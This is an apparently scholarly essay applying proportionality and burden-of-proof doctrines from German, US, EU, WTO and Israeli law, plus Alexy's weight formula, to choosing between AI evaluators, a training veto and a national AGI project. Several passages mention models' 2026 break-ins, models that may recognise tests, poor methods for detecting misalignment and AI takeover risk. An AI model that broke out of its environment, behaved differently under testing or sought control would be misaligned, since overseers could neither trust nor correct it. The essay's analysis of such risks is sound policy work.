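In *Federal pandemic emergency brake II (school closures)* (2021), the companion to the order on curfews, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to compare two controls whose effectiveness was uncertain. A law of April 2021 stopped classroom lessons in any district where the weekly number of new infections exceeded 165 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. Pupils and parents argued that schools could stay open if everyone followed hygiene rules and took two tests a week.

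The Court agreed that testing would burden pupils much less than closing their schools. The necessity step therefore depended on whether testing would have worked as well, and the Court asked its experts to compare the two. A data analysis group at the University of Munich thought open schools with testing would curb the virus better than closed ones. None of the other experts agreed that testing was clearly better. They pointed out that only closing schools was certain to prevent infections there, and that keeping them open would require at least PCR tests, which are more sensitive than rapid ones. The Charité, Berlin's university hospital, said there was not enough capacity to run PCR tests at every school.

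The Court applied two rules that can conflict. When a measure seriously interferes with people's rights, the state may not simply resolve factual uncertainty against those people. But when the measure protects very important interests and the legislature has little chance of reaching reliable conclusions, the Court asks only whether the legislature's forecast was tenable. The experts had said nothing that made the forecast untenable, so the Court upheld the school closures.

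At the necessity step, the uncertainty counted mostly against the pupils after all, because nobody could clearly establish that testing was equally effective. The word "simply" still gave them some protection, because the legislature needed a forecast with some basis in evidence, and the judges read the experts' statements to check that it had one. The Court also allows the legislature less discretion as the interference gets more severe, and more as the subject gets more complicated. A national AI project would probably be both severe and complicated, since it would shut down part of an industry based on very difficult predictions.

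The Court had reasons for not deciding the scientific question itself. A commentary by Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, an academic project on legal responses to the pandemic, explains that courts usually rule years after a law passes, when better evidence is available. Here the Court ruled after about half a year and could hardly claim to know more than parliament had. It also judged the law by what the legislature could know when passing it, and it considered a parliament, which voters can remove, the right body to choose between very important interests when the facts are unclear. In return, the Court expected the legislature to keep improving its evidence the longer the restrictions lasted.

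An AI company suing in Germany would face similar difficulties. Suppose one respected research group testified that outside evaluators would reduce the risk more than a national project, and nine other groups said they did not know. The company would probably lose at the necessity step, even though nobody had testified that the national project was better.

### American courts and unproven alternatives

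Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the government, and the Playboy case about scrambled cable channels shows how much this can matter. For more than a year, blocking on request was the only rule in force, and fewer than one subscriber in two hundred asked for it. The government took this as proof that the milder rule had failed. The Supreme Court thought that few parents might have known about the rule, or that few households might have had a problem with the channels. The government lost because it had mostly anecdotes about how often children saw anything, so it could not rule out these explanations.

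In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Court considered a law that made it a crime for commercial websites to post material harmful to minors unless they checked visitors' ages. The challengers said parents could use filtering software instead. Five of the nine justices kept the law blocked because the government had not shown that filters were less effective. Filters had obvious flaws, but they could also block foreign websites, which the law could do little about. The majority sent the case back for a trial, partly because the evidence on the technology was about five years old.

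Justice Breyer, dissenting, said that the Court had made the wrong comparison. Parents already had filters when Congress passed the law, so he thought the question was whether filters plus the law would protect children better than filters alone. He pointed out that doing nothing new is always less restrictive than passing a law. The same disagreement could arise over AI. If outside evaluators already work in every lab, a company will call them an alternative to a veto, while the government will argue that adding a veto improves on having evaluators alone.

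These cases apply to fewer laws than they once seemed to. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, so Texas did not have to disprove every milder alternative. Rational-basis review, which courts apply to ordinary economic regulation, puts the whole burden on the challenger. Given the invented ranges, a US government would therefore lose a challenge to its national project under strict scrutiny and easily win one under rational-basis review.

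### Precaution and conjecture in EU law

The precautionary principle allows a public authority to act against a danger before science has established that it is real. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes how the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, limited the principle in two judgments of September 2002, the better known of which is *Pfizer*.

In 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Officials feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass the resistance on to people. The EU banned the drug even though its own scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that data from Denmark did not justify a ban, and that nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance moved from animals to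 humans. Denmark submitted a further study, on live rats, before the ban, but the committee said it added nothing new.

The Court ruled against Pfizer. It did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real or serious, because an authority that had to wait for the harm could not prevent it. But it held that a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture, is not enough. Experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the evidence allows, and they must be excellent, independent and open about their reasoning. Elected or politically accountable officials then decide how much risk is acceptable. They may reject their experts' conclusion only if they give reasons that are at least as scientifically rigorous. The Court checks whether the officials made a manifest error, but it does not choose between scientific opinions.

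Precaution makes several steps of the proportionality test easier for the government to pass. The aim can be legitimate even if the danger is unproven. At the suitability and necessity steps, the Court applies the same lenient standard as in *Fedesa*. The Court also treated a comparison of costs and benefits as part of the test, and rejected Pfizer's argument that the ban was disproportionate. According to a case summary from the United Nations Environment Programme, all of Pfizer's claims failed.

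An EU training license would need a better basis than Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet. Independent experts would have to assess how a misaligned model could cause such harm, how likely the harm is, and how serious it would be. The break-ins of 2026 would help the government, because a judge who had read about them would probably not dismiss the danger as conjecture, even though nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is.

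*Pfizer* is less useful for choosing between a veto and a national project. Banning an antibiotic in feed was certain to end its legal use there, so the main doubt was about the danger. With AI, the effectiveness of the controls is as uncertain as the danger. A government can cite *Pfizer* to justify acting on an uncertain danger, but it needs another reason for choosing the most burdensome control when a milder one might work better.

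### Deference on science

Trade lawyers have argued for decades about how closely judges should examine a government's evidence. They have argued mostly about a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Eight years after *Fedesa*, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban because trade rules require health measures to rest on a risk assessment.

Sykes (2002), in *Domestic Regulation, Sovereignty, and Scientific Evidence Requirements*, doubts that such requirements can work when the science is seriously uncertain. They are meant to expose protectionism. If a rule keeps out foreign goods and nobody has evidence of a danger, the government's motives look suspicious. But Europe's ban on all growth hormones seems to have been sincere. Ministers imposed it in response to reports that young children had developed breasts after eating beef treated with the hormone DES. The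 Appellate Body said that a government may act on a very small risk and may follow a minority of scientists, but it still ruled against the ban because international studies had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly.

Sykes concludes that judges must either accept almost any evidence, which leaves the requirement meaning little, or demand convincing evidence, which takes away governments' right to decide which risks to accept. There is a middle ground only where someone can resolve the uncertainty quickly and cheaply. Sykes does not expect judges to escape the problem by checking whether a government treats similar risks alike.

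Some questions about AI controls may fall in that middle ground. One is whether outside evaluators would notice a hidden internet connection in a test environment, because a government could set up such environments and see how many the evaluators find. The middle ground does not include the question of whether a national project would be less likely to lose control of a superhuman model.

Guzman (2005), in *Food Fears*, agrees that there is little middle ground and favors deference. WTO panels are badly placed to judge science or guess how much risk a country will tolerate, and governments tend to resist when outsiders overrule them on health. After losing, Europe kept its hormone ban, and the United States won the right to impose up to $117 million a year in trade sanctions. Guzman would have panels accept a government's view of the science, its tolerance for risk, and the connection between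 the risk and the measure. They would still check whether the government had been open about its reasons, whether it had discriminated, and whether it had restricted trade more than necessary.

This last check is hard to combine with deference on science. To decide whether a milder measure would be enough, a panel must decide how well it works, which is a scientific question. If judges had to accept an estimate that the veto removes 30 percent of the risk and the national project 90 percent, the company could not win at the necessity step. A government would still fail the check if its own experts had found the veto equally good, or if it had never asked them about it.

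Guzman's case for deference is also stronger for the WTO than for a national court. An American judge who reviews an American AI law does not overrule a foreign country, and the government will normally obey the ruling. The judge still knows less about AI than an expert agency, but the agency may gain power from the measure it defends. That is a reason to ask for the agency's evidence, even if the judge ends up trusting the agency.

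### What anyone knows about the controls today

Anthropic publishes an unusual amount about the risks of its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into separate claims and rates how likely each is. It calls hidden, severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior very unlikely. If such misalignment exists, the report rates it only "somewhat likely" that the company's precautions would prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

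Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR then examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well, and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

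If the risk is low mainly because the models are still too weak, a finding of low risk is little evidence that the existing controls work, and it will stop being reassuring as the models improve. A judge could easily misread such a finding as showing that the controls work and that the country therefore needs nothing more restrictive.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like an employee's, because some information relevant to safety would help malicious people or competitors if it were published. The closer access has not produced clear answers so far. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, meaning AI that does AI research. In November, with much more information, METR's *Review of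 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from this source had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore cannot check most of the reasoning. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw it were very uncertain how to combine it.

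In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the problem is more basic than secrecy, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at the tests. Cotra worries that people are talking about auditors who verify safety claims before companies have made any claims precise enough to verify.

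Even simple controls can fail for a long time before anyone notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. An expert who estimated the effect of those filters in early 2026 would have assumed they were on.

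This uncertainty weakens the company's case in the example more than it strengthens the government's. If the people with the best access can't say that a lab's controls would work, the company can't clearly establish that evaluators, or evaluators plus a veto, would be enough. But a national project would hire many of the same researchers and use many of the same methods to look for misalignment. Poor detection methods are the shared unknown in the formulas above, and they lower the estimate for every option. METR's findings are good evidence that the present risk is hard to measure, but they aren't evidence that centralized development would reduce it more than centralized oversight would.

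### When precaution cuts both ways

Supporters of central control often say that when an error could be irreversible, society should err on the side of safety. Critics can use the same argument against central control, because a government or company that controls the only highly capable AI might use it to entrench itself, and that might be irreversible too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle because, if every option carries some uncertain danger, a rule against uncertain dangers forbids every option, including doing nothing.

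Comparing the evidence for the two dangers is unlikely to answer the objection, because neither danger looks like mere conjecture by the standard in *Pfizer*. The 2026 incidents support the fear of losing control of a model. Many governments have used emergency powers or a monopoly of force against their opponents, though none of them had an AI project of this kind. For both dangers, it takes judgment to infer the risk of a permanent global disaster from what has happened so far.

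Supporters of a national project can also reasonably reply that concentrated power might do harm, but people would usually have some time to notice and resist it, while a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe within hours. This argument is weaker if the project's AI replaces the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a ruler would otherwise need, because their refusal is one of the main ways people resist.

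The objection faces a problem in court because *Pfizer* lets authorities act as a precaution but gives citizens no matching right to stop them as a precaution. At the necessity step, the danger of concentrated power counts mainly as a burden on the public. This makes it easier to show that the veto is milder than the national project, but not that it is equally effective, which the company can't prove under the German rule.

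The objection does defeat one argument about the burden of proof. A government can't say that the company should bear that burden merely because a mistake in the company's favor might be irreversible, since a mistake in the government's favor might be too. It has to explain why the first mistake would be worse or more likely.

### Choosing who must prove what

Courts use only some of the possible rules. The table applies five rules to the company's argument that a veto would be as good as a national project, using the ranges from −10 to +10 points for the difference.

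| Rule | Where it applies | Result for the national project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company must clearly establish that the veto is as effective | Germany, when the danger is grave and knowledge is limited | Passes | The less anyone knows, the easier it is for the government to win |
| The government must prove that the veto is less effective | US strict scrutiny | Fails | The evidence may not exist until after a catastrophe |
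| The government must base its choice on an independent expert assessment | EU precaution cases | Passes if the assessment gives a sound reason to prefer it | Thorough paperwork may support a poor measure |
| Whoever controls the evidence must produce it | Some questions in ordinary lawsuits | Depends on what the labs and the government disclose | Many challengers have no evidence to produce |
| The government must prove more as the burden it imposes grows | In part, the German margin of appreciation | Probably fails, though a veto might pass | Someone must first decide which burdens are heavier |

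The rule about who controls the evidence is attractive because AI companies know far more about their models than courts or regulators do. If a company says that evaluators are good enough, it should let the judges see what the evaluators found, in confidence if necessary. If it refuses, the judges could assume that the missing material would not have helped the company. The same rule should apply to the government's plans for its own project. The German court came close to this idea when it asked the experts on schools whether any gaps in the data came from the nature of the virus or from causes that someone could have fixed.

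The rule would be unfair to a university group that sues because it can't train a model. It has no confidential evaluations to hand over. In that case, a court could order the large labs to supply the evidence, even though they are not suing.

Letting companies interpret their own evidence is different from making them produce it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. A judge should want to hear from people who saw the same records and have no stake in how they are interpreted.

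Requiring more proof for heavier burdens makes sense if wrongly choosing the heavier burden does more harm than wrongly choosing the lighter one. In the example, a government that wrongly chooses either the veto or the national project gives up at most 10 points of protection, but wrongly choosing the project also imposes 50 extra points of burden. So when nobody knows which option is safer, it seems reasonable to make the government show some positive evidence for the project.

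The government should probably have to prove less for the step from evaluators to a veto. The veto adds 20 points of burden and keeps the evaluators, so a mistaken veto wastes money and time but need not make anyone less safe. The size of the danger also matters, because waiting for proof does more harm when the danger is greater. Ten percentage points of protection lower the yearly risk by 0.2 in a thousand if the present risk is 2 in a thousand, but by 2 in a thousand if the present risk is ten times higher.

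An analyst free to choose among these rules could combine them. The government would first get an independent assessment of the difference between the options, as in *Pfizer*, and the labs would have to open their records to the assessors. The government could then add a control to the existing ones if it had a plausible, expert-backed reason to think the control would help. It would need evidence of an actual advantage before it replaced many developers with one. This combination would fail to protect the public if a national project were much safer but nobody could show it in advance. It would, however, prevent a government from using its own ignorance as a reason to close down an industry.

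Judges usually have to apply the rule their legal system gives them, but legislatures can change it. Montana did so with its Right to Compute Act, which puts the burden on the state. In Calvin's reading, Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill seems to set a very high bar for the government to block a model.

A licensing law has to assign a second burden of proof, for each training run. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If AI developers had to show the same for a planned model, today's evidence would rarely be good enough, and the license would work much like a ban. If the authority instead had to show that the model would be dangerous, it could rarely do so, and labs could train almost anything. Either law could be called a veto over training, but how much of the risk option C removes depends heavily on which one the legislature passes.

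## Weighing extra safety against concentrated power

Suppose the national project, option D, has passed the necessity step because the company could not prove that a training veto, option C, would work as well. On the most hopeful of the invented estimates, the project removes 90 percent of the risk of a catastrophe and the veto removes 80 percent. Choosing the project over the veto therefore gains only 10 points of risk reduction and adds 50 points of burden. At the balancing step, the government will point to the full 90 percent, which makes almost any burden look acceptable.

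The company can make the same mistake in reverse by counting every drawback of the project, including delays to useful models that a veto would also cause. Both sides should compare the project with what the government would do without it. In some countries that might be nothing, for instance because parliament would never pass a licensing law, and the project's total benefit would then be the right figure. But a government should have to show this, or it could improve its case by refusing to consider a veto.

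Israel's High Court makes this comparison part of its test. According to *The Benefits and Dangers of Proportionality Review in Israel's High Court*, the court's last step is to check whether an alternative would achieve slightly less of the goal but do much less damage to rights. The best-known example is *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel*, a 2004 case about the route of the security fence near Jerusalem. The judges accepted that the military commander had chosen the route for security rather than political reasons. They also deferred to the commander's view that it was safer than the route a group of security experts preferred. But they held that the small gain in security did not justify the much greater harm to villagers whom the fence would cut off from their land. *The Formal and the Substantive Meanings of Proportionality* (2014) reports that they struck down most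 of the planned route north of Jerusalem for this reason.

*The Benefits and Dangers* calls this step the upper limit of judicial activism anywhere in the world, because the Court can reject a measure even though nothing milder would have fully achieved the goal. In an AI case, the judges would be telling a government to accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe, which many courts would hesitate to do. A legislature or a policy analyst can make the same comparison without raising the question of who has the authority to do so.

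### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that judges can balance competing principles in an orderly way. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) starts from the rule that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The importance of the aim depends on how much it would suffer without the measure. This supports the marginal comparison, as long as the measure is compared with the next best alternative instead of with doing nothing.

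Each side of the balance has three factors:

- Intensity is how seriously the measure harms an interest or, on the other side, how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure. Light is 1, moderate is 2 and serious is 4.
- Abstract weight is how important the interest or aim is in general, whatever the facts of the case. It has the same scale. The right to life, for example, weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes.
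- Reliability is how well established the factual assumptions are. Reliable assumptions get 1, plausible ones 1/2, and those that are merely not evidently false 1/4.

The formula multiplies the three factors on each side and divides one product by the other:

> (intensity × abstract weight × reliability, for the infringed interest) ÷ (intensity × abstract weight × reliability, for the aim)

The measure fails if the result is above 1, because the harm outweighs the benefit, and passes if the result is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the choice to the legislature. Borowski explains in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that under the usual definition a measure is disproportionate only if its harm outweighs its benefit, so the government gets the benefit of the doubt in a stalemate. The mathematics doesn't require this, and a legal system could decide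 stalemates against the government instead.

Alexy applies the scale to two insults that the satirical magazine *Titanic* printed about a paraplegic reserve officer. A regional court had ordered the magazine to pay 12,000 marks in damages, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court regarded as a serious interference with free expression. The magazine had first called the officer a "born Murderer" in a running joke about people's surnames at birth. The Court rated the harm to the officer as moderate at most. With equal abstract weights and reliable facts, dividing the serious interference (4) by the moderate harm (2) gives 2, so damages for this insult were disproportionate. In a later issue the magazine called the officer a "cripple". The Court considered this a serious and humiliating attack, so the result is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. The Court let the damages for this insult stand.

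The steps double because Alexy believes a right should gain strength disproportionately as the interference with it gets worse. A finer version of the scale has nine steps, from 1 to 256, and life imprisonment for dropping a cigar butt in the street would score 256. If the steps ran from 1 to 9 and the judge subtracted instead of dividing, the same punishment would score only 8, not much more than a far milder injustice.

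The reliability factor matters most for AI. In a case about cannabis, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a criminal ban although it found the legislature's assumptions about public health no more than plausible. Alexy uses the formula to infer how serious the Court must have considered the ban's interference with liberty. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which counts as 4, uncertainty reduced its weight to 2. The interference with liberty was certain, so the Court must have considered it moderate at most, or the result would have been above 1 and the ban would have failed. When the two interests have equal abstract weight, a serious and certain interference needs a reliable justification.

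### Dispersed power in the formula

An analyst can treat dispersed power as the infringed interest in the formula, though a judge usually cannot. The ratings below are only illustrative.

A national project that replaces every other leading developer seriously harms the dispersal of power, so the intensity is 4. The abstract weight is also 4, on the view that people who lose the protection of dispersed power may find it hard to defend any other right. The reliability is 1/2 because the project would certainly leave only one leading developer, but it is only plausible that someone would abuse the resulting power.

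On the other side, preventing a catastrophe gets 4 for intensity and 4 for abstract weight. The claim that a single project would prevent one gets 1/4, because nobody has tried such a project and the methods for detecting misaligned models are poor. The result is:

> (4 × 4 × 1/2) ÷ (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 8 ÷ 4 = 2

The project fails. If better evidence raised just one of the six ratings, the reliability of the safety claim, by a single step to 1/2, the result would be 8 ÷ 8 = 1, and the legislature could choose.

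Both results count all the safety the project provides. If the government could have a veto instead, the project's intensity on the safety side should reflect only the safety it adds beyond the veto. Suppose that intensity is light. The table also compares the veto with option B, outside evaluators alone. In the example, the veto adds about as much safety to B as the project might add to the veto, but it leaves many developers in place, so its effect on dispersed power is also light.

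| Comparison | Loss of dispersed power | Gain in safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project instead of nothing, weak safety evidence | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 2: fails |
| Project instead of nothing, plausible safety evidence | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 1: legislature chooses |
| Project instead of veto, plausible safety evidence | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 4: fails |
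| Veto in addition to evaluators, plausible safety evidence | 1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1: legislature chooses |

The loss of dispersed power also has to be measured at the margin. If the licensing authority had already refused everyone except two or three companies, moving to a single project might cause only a moderate further loss. The result in the third row would then be 2, and the project would still fail.

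Supporters of the project will object to the word "light", and they may be right. If the present risk is 2 in a thousand per year, 10 percentage points of protection prevent one catastrophe in five thousand years. This saves an average of 0.2 lives a year if the catastrophe kills a thousand people, the smallest number that counts in the example, and 1.6 million if it kills all eight billion people on Earth. A three-step scale cannot represent both. If the project's extra safety concerns human extinction, "serious" seems a fairer rating, and the third row also becomes a stalemate.

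An analyst can easily count the same doubt twice by confusing probability with reliability. A low chance of catastrophe should lower the intensity of the threat, while doubt about the estimate should lower the estimate's reliability. A fair die, for example, is unlikely to land on four, but the estimate of a one-in-six chance is perfectly reliable. Lowering both intensity and reliability because a catastrophe seems unlikely makes the case for safety look weaker than it is.

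A longer version of the formula, which Borowski reproduces, handles more than two interests by adding up the products on each side. If the company's freedom of occupation gets 4 for intensity, 2 for abstract weight and 1 for reliability, it adds 8 to the burden, and the stalemate in the second row becomes 16 ÷ 8 = 2. The government can add interests too, so each side has a reason to divide one concern into several. Counting "dispersed power", "accountability" and "protection against coups" separately would triple the burden, although they largely overlap.

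### Whether the two values can share a scale

Many critics deny that anyone can weigh such different things against each other. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that there are no rational standards for this weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. It does seem strange to say that an independent group of AI companies is worth some percentage points of catastrophe risk.

Alexy replies that judges only have to compare how important the things being weighed are from the point of view of the constitution, not the things themselves. A shared point of view and a rough scale are enough for this. People disagree about what the constitution values, but they give reasons and argue as though one answer could be better than another.

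This reply works better for the company's freedom of occupation than for dispersed power, because German judges have decades of precedent on what counts as a serious restriction of an occupation but none on how bad it is for one organization to control the most capable AI. The reply also assumes a single constitution, so it would do little to help two countries negotiating a joint project.

Still, a legislature has to choose between a veto and a national project, and any choice implies a view about which loss is worse. Some comparisons also don't need a common unit. Almost everyone would give up a little competition between AI companies to prevent a likely massacre, and almost nobody would accept a dictatorship to prevent a minor data leak. The objection is most persuasive between these extremes, where Alexy would often find a stalemate anyway.

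### False precision

Assigning numbers to a judgment can make it look like a measurement. Alexy accepts that nobody can rate interests on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and uses the numbers to illustrate how legal arguments fit together. Judges can often tell a light restriction from a serious one, but they have more trouble with a nine-step scale. With 27 steps, they would have to decide whether a restriction was "seriously slightly moderate", a rating nobody can understand, let alone justify.

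*Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte* (Silva Sampaio, 2026) explains and criticizes a stricter version of the formula proposed by the Lisbon legal theorist David Duarte. Duarte drops abstract weight, because nothing in the two rules behind Alexy's formula supports it, and replaces the single fraction with two tests that a measure must pass. The first is that the gains must be at least as great as the losses. If they are, the certainty of the factual assumptions must also be at least as great as the losses.

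Duarte separates the tests because, in Alexy's formula, certainty can make up for a lack of benefit. Suppose a measure is certain to bring a moderate benefit, but would also seriously harm another interest if some barely tenable assumptions hold. With equal abstract weights, Alexy's formula gives (4 × 1/4) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1/2, so the measure passes even though the harm would be greater than the benefit. Duarte would reject it. Alexy's result seems more sensible here, because people reasonably give less weight to a harm that may never happen.

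The two versions give different results for the national project. On a three-step scale, the project has gains of 4 and losses of 4 compared with doing nothing, so it passes Duarte's first test. But losses of 4 require certainty of 4, the highest level, and plausible evidence would count only as 2. The project therefore fails under Duarte's version, whereas Alexy's formula produced a stalemate. In effect, Duarte's version forbids any serious restriction based on uncertain predictions, which would rule out most strong measures against new dangers.

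Silva Sampaio doubts that it makes sense to compare an amount of certainty with an amount of loss. Uncertainty affects how much anyone can say about the gains and losses, so it may belong in the reasons for each rating instead of in a separate test. For Silva Sampaio, the fatal objection is that Duarte needs exact quantities of gain, loss and certainty, which brings back the problem that the values share no scale. The article proposes replacing the formula with a model based on reasons for and against a measure.

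Two formulas from the same tradition give different answers, so an analyst should not treat either answer as a finding. The formulas are more useful for finding where people disagree. A supporter and an opponent of the project can each fill in the six ratings. If they differ only on the reliability of the safety claim, they can stop arguing about the value of freedom and look for better evidence about that claim.

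### Whether balancing erodes rights

In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), Stavros Tsakyrakis argues that balancing turns rights into ordinary interests, which can be outweighed whenever the competing interests are strong enough. In his view, judges then seem to be measuring something when they should be making a moral argument about whether the government may treat people this way at all.

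Klatt and Meister argue in *Proportionality—a benefit to human rights?* (2012) that balancing does not replace moral argument. A judge who calls an interference with a right serious has to explain why, and that explanation draws on moral reasons. A legal system can also give important rights a high abstract weight, so that ordinary interests rarely outweigh them.

This answer works well in most cases but less well for catastrophes. On Alexy's simple scale, an infringed right can score at most 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. A catastrophe that would certainly follow without the measure also scores 16. The best result for the right is therefore a stalemate, which the government wins. This means no right could defeat a measure that was reliably needed to prevent a catastrophe, however badly the measure treated people.

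Some readers will find this acceptable, since a right that protects a few people is hard to defend if upholding it would kill everyone. But the protection of rights then depends almost entirely on how carefully judges examine the government's evidence and whether they count only the extra safety. A government that could claim the full 16 for every AI measure would win every time. Constitutions can also exempt some rules from balancing. Germany's constitution forbids torture whatever the benefit, and a legislature could likewise decide that no AI project may be under one person's control, even if that seemed slightly safer.

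### What a single project would do

The ratings still depend on what a single project would do. Forethought discusses the main effects in its note on whether there should be one Western AGI project.

The best argument for a single project is that competing labs have a reason to neglect safety to stay ahead. With no domestic rivals, the project could take more time. Forethought thinks this advantage may be smaller than it looks. Teams within the project might race each other, regulators could slow several labs down, and customers who can tell which systems are safer may buy from the labs that make them.

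The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling the computing power of all the American labs could help the project move faster and build a larger lead, which would let it pause at the most dangerous time, when AI systems are passing human ability. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the United States down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. The project might also be slower than expected, because it would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative than competing companies. And if its founders had promised to beat China, politicians might find it hard to approve a pause even with a comfortable lead. The American lead over the best open Chinese model is only about three months, so a pause would have to be short unless pooling lengthened the lead a lot.

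Security is the other main argument for centralizing. A single project has fewer systems to guard, and the government could give it the best protection available. When several labs have the same capability, a thief only has to break into the least protected one. But some weak points increase with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project might have more of them than several smaller labs. The government could also provide strong security to private labs or require them to have it. Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves. Such a project might keep out criminals and weaker states but still fail to keep out China, which has more resources and would have a stronger motive.

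A single project would concentrate power, which must be weighed against these possible benefits. A president has limited time, so one project would probably work much more closely with the White House than any of several labs could. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, and no rival would have anything similar. A small group inside the project or the government could keep those systems to itself and perhaps use them to seize permanent control. Rules like those for Davidson's Pre-Training Project could limit this risk, but Forethought had seen no plan that looked strong enough, and it is unclear what would make the project obey them once it became extremely powerful.

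Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but that it is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. The comparison is mostly between a single project and well-regulated labs, rather than an uncontrolled race. The argument therefore supports choosing oversight over a national project, but does not support opposing both.

### If an AI takeover is more likely

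Forethought lists several ways its conclusion could be wrong. An especially important one is that it puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than the estimates of many people who study the subject, and it had not modeled how the result depends on that figure. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is much more likely can accept everything in the note about coups and still favor a single project, because it hardly matters which humans would have held power if AI takes control instead.

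A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a single project reduces the chance of an AI takeover by a tenth but, if humans keep control, leads to a permanent dictatorship 2 percent of the time. Suppose also that competing labs never lead to dictatorship, and that takeover and dictatorship are equally bad.

| Chance of takeover with competing labs | Total chance of disaster with a single project | Better choice |
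|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% + (91% × 2%) = 10.8% | Competing labs |
| 50% | 45% + (55% × 2%) = 46.1% | Single project |

The two choices are equally risky when the chance of takeover is about 17 percent. Above that, the single project is safer, even though the danger of dictatorship in the calculation has not changed.

However, this result also assumes that centralizing makes a takeover less likely. Forethought doubts that it would reduce the risk much, because China might speed up. If the project increased the chance of a takeover by a tenth, competing labs would be the better choice at every level of risk, and the project would look worse as the starting risk rose. With a 50 percent starting chance of takeover, the total for the project would be 55% + (45% × 2%), or 55.9 percent. The case for a single project therefore needs a reason to believe that the project would be more careful, as well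 as pessimism about AI.

Supporters of centralization can point out that every additional lab that builds a highly capable system is another chance to build a misaligned one, and that one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Centralizing might also slow progress, which would give researchers more time to solve the technical problems. But labs use similar methods, so their chances of failure are not independent, and a single project would still build one system after another. Slowing down helps only if other countries do not use the time to catch up. The whole country would also depend on whoever the government put in charge. A careless director can do a great deal of damage even at one lab among five, but with a single project there would be no domestic competitor that might do better.

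### When both mistakes may be permanent

Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) offers two principles for dangers that may be permanent, as an AI takeover or an entrenched dictatorship might be. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should be willing to accept some expense now to keep the option of preventing it later, when they know more. When a harm would be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people tend to underestimate how much such losses matter.

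Sunstein recognizes that precautions can be irreversible too. A country can't recover the money it spends on cutting greenhouse gases if the danger turns out to be small. It is fairly easy to say whether losing that money would be worse than what might otherwise be lost, a stable climate. The choice between a veto and a national project is harder because each side fears a permanent loss of control over the future.

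One way to decide is to avoid the option with the worst possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Sunstein thinks this rule can make sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but only if avoiding the worst outcome does not itself cause ruinous harm. Permanent tyranny would be such a harm. Applying the rule also requires deciding whether human extinction is worse than permanent tyranny. Most people would probably say it is, since even a very stable tyranny might eventually fall. But if a project only slightly lowers the chance of extinction and greatly raises the chance of tyranny, the rule gives the wrong answer because it ignores probabilities.

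The idea of buying an option is more helpful. A country that starts with a training veto can still set up a national project later, because the labs, their staff and their computers will still be there. Moving from a national project to a veto is much harder. Once the project has absorbed the researchers and the chips, a new competitor would need years to catch up, and the people in charge might not allow it. Under Sunstein's first principle, this is a reason to try the veto first, even if the project might be somewhat safer.

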